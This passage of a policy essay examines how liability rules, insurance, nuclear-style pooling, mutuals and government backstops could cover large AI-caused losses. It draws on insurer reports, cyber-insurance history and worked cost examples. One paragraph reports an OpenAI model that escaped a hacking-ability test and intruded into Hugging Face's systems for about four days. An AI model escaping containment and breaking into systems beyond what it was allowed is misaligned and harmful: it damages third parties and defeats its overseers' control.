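Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company's insurance had not paid all of its $1.5 billion settlement, and that the company had promised some parties compensation with no upper limit. Companies going public have legal reasons to list every danger, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a disaster is. The settlement is better evidence of a gap in cover because Anthropic has already had to pay.

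Reinsurance brokers give similar reasons for caution. CSIS quotes Lockton Re's February 2026 finding that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks. Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers could not judge the most capable models, partly because developers restrict access to them. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports that Gallagher Re also considers the usual tests a poor basis for insurance, because they measure accuracy on fixed sets of questions.

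An incident in July 2026 gave insurers another reason to worry. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days in its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test of its hacking ability. The Insurance Services Office had already confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. If OpenAI had not come forward and nobody had traced the attack, Hugging Face would have been the kind of victim a share rule is meant to help.

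### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Some supporters of AI liability hope insurers will become private safety regulators. The Institute for Law & AI has published an argument that an insurer profits from every loss it prevents after selling a policy, so it has reason to monitor clients and pay for safety research, as car insurers have done with headlight design. CSIS gives the older example of the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896 and which still drafts many American safety codes.

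Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report about AI policy in California, point out that insurance is unlikely to have this effect without liability. An insurer that will never have to pay for untraceable break-ins has no reason to help prevent them, but a share rule would give it one.

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would use the opportunity well. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which American officials hoped in 2012 would improve security by rewarding companies that took precautions. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) explains that insurers instead sent out long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set the encryption up properly. Most insurers then based premiums on revenue and industry, so better security earned no discount.

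*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Schwarcz and Wolff, argues that insurers often lack evidence about which precautions work. The lawyers whom insurers provide after a cyberattack sometimes discourage clients from recording what safeguards were in place, in case a claimant obtains the record. A sudden rise in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder to assess, because a victim may never learn that AI was involved. They make an exception for harms that are frequent and visible, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

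Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be true, because an insurer can insist on a simple precaution that everyone agrees is useful without being able to tell which of two clients is safer overall. Such insistence would probably be enough to make developers check their customers' identities, but proportional liability requires insurers to make much finer distinctions between clients.

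If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, insurers could undo some of the advantage of proportional liability. In the earlier example of ten developers with $10 million of expected harm each, if one developer halved its risk, a court using accurate shares would reduce its expected liability by $5 million a year. But if insurers charged all ten the same rate per dollar of revenue, each premium would fall by $500,000, and the safer developer would gain no more than under market-share liability.

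This matters less when insurance covers only a small part of the loss. Suppose the ten developers together create a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, and this developer has $300 million of cover. Its share of the loss would be $1 billion, so it would have to pay $700 million itself, an expected cost of $7 million a year. If it halves its risk, its share falls to $526 million and the chance of a disaster to 0.95 per cent, so its own expected cost falls to about $2.1 million. It saves about $4.9 million a year even if its premium never changes. The shortage of insurance therefore leaves a rich developer with nearly all of its incentive to take care. A small developer has much less incentive, because it could not pay $700 million and so would not fear losing it.

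Better information would help insurers under any liability rule. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports of AI incidents, as American law is beginning to do for cyberattacks. CSIS proposes a national incident database and licensed independent organisations that would check developers' safety claims. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme, in which officials describe an imaginary attack and ask insurers what it would cost them. That would show insurers how much they could lose in one event, but not how likely it is.

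### How nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents

American nuclear power is the best-known example of an industry that shares the cost of one member's accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not offer enough cover for commercial reactors, and it has since extended the scheme to 2065.

Compensation comes in two layers. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which pays first. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large commercial reactors, including the operator responsible, pay a charge afterwards. The charge is limited to about $158 million per reactor for each accident and about $25 million per reactor in a year. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent can be added for legal costs. Operators owe nothing beyond these layers, and Congress must decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The table assumes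 95 reactors and leaves out the surcharge.

| Cost of the accident | Private insurance pays | All operators pay | Charge per reactor | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5bn | $500m | $4.5bn | $47m | $0 |
| $20bn | $500m | $15bn | $158m | $4.5bn |

The charge is the same for every reactor, however safe it is. If an operator with one reactor prevents a dollar of harm in the second layer, it therefore saves only about one cent, which is an extreme form of the weakness in market-share liability. Other pressures on reactor operators make up for this weak incentive. A federal agency inspects every plant, and an operator that has a serious accident is likely to lose a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI developer, by contrast, does not lose its model when the model helps criminals break into a company.

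It is unclear whether sharing the cost has made nuclear operators watch each other. The shared layer dates from 1975, but operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants, only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident is therefore the likelier cause. Private insurance covered the claims from the accident, and operators have never had to pay the shared charge.

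CSIS points out that reactors are few, are in known places and have one regulator, so it is easy to tell whether an accident has happened and who must contribute. A flaw in an AI model could hurt thousands of unconnected businesses. The pool would also be much smaller. Ten developers paying $158 million each would raise about $1.6 billion. To cover a $10 billion disaster after $300 million of insurance, they would each have to pay $970 million.

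A pool of this kind would help with untraceable harm because it could pay once a court was satisfied that some member's model had caused the loss, without the court having to decide which. Congress did not need this for reactors, because the source of a nuclear accident is easy to identify. For AI, the arrangement would amount to market-share liability if members contributed according to sales, or proportional liability if they contributed according to measured risk, except that a fund would make the payments.

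### Mutuals, guaranty funds, compulsory cover and government backstops

Developers could set up a pool as a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Friedman, whose rule would make developers cover a bankrupt rival's damages, suggests offering basic cover to members that meet minimum safety standards and further layers to those that do more. A mutual might answer the sceptics' objection that ordinary insurers lack expertise, since its members would have it. But members would have to let competitors' inspectors see their models.

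A mutual cannot diversify away the risk of a disaster that hits all its members at once. If the ten developers paid premiums equal to their expected losses, they would together contribute $100 million a year and need a century to save $10 billion. If a disaster happened in the third year, the fund would hold only $300 million. The mutual would have to buy reinsurance or reserve the right to demand more money from its members afterwards, as the nuclear scheme does.

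State guaranty funds, on which Friedman modelled his rule, pay a failed insurer's claims only up to a limit, typically a few hundred thousand dollars per claim. A fund might therefore pay the father's $100,000 if it covered his insurer, but it would barely help the victim of a $100 million break-in. The funds give surviving insurers some reason to want strict supervision of weak competitors, because the survivors pay if one fails, but they also give policyholders less reason to choose a sound insurer.

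Compulsory insurance would stop small firms from operating without the means to pay damages, as it did among Texas oil drillers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require it of AI companies, as they do of nuclear operators. The effect of a requirement depends on whether insurers will sell the cover. If a legislature demanded $1 billion of cover and insurers offered only $300 million, it would unintentionally ban AI development. It could avoid this by accepting proof of a developer's own assets instead, but that would suit frontier developers far better than newcomers. If insurers did offer the cover, they would decide which developers could operate, and the sceptics' account of cyber insurance gives little reason to expect them to choose the safest.

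Governments have often stepped in when insurers withdrew. After two IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism and the British government helped to create a pool called Pool Re. The United States set up its own terrorism programme in 2002. A similar backstop for AI would encourage insurers to sell policies by limiting what they could lose.

If the government provided the backstop for free, developers would have less reason to prevent a disaster. Suppose it paid everything above the first $1 billion of a $10 billion loss, with the ten developers sharing the rest in proportion to risk. Each developer's expected cost would fall from $10 million to $1 million a year, and one that halved its risk would save $500,000 while preventing $5 million of harm. A fee based on each developer's risk could restore the incentive, but the government would then have to measure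 that risk, which private insurers have found so difficult. Recovering the money from the industry afterwards would protect taxpayers, but a levy on sales would again treat safe and careless developers alike.

Investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would draw on far more capital than insurers have. But they would need a precise definition of an AI disaster, and investors would have to estimate its probability with no more data than the insurers who have declined to cover it.

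### Losses larger than any of these arrangements

The amounts below come from different industries and countries' schemes, so they indicate scale and not what an AI victim could claim.

| Source of money | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy | $50m per client |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300m |
| US nuclear scheme | about $15.5bn per accident |
| US terrorism programme, insurers and government together | $100bn a year |

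The $10 billion attack on a power grid would exhaust any AI policy now on sale, but a scheme as large as the nuclear one could pay for it. Friedman's two comparisons are Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic. A loss the size of Katrina's would exceed even the terrorism programme's yearly limit, and one the size of the pandemic's would be 160 times that limit. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million for each death, the damages would be $10 trillion, or $1 trillion each if divided among ten developers.
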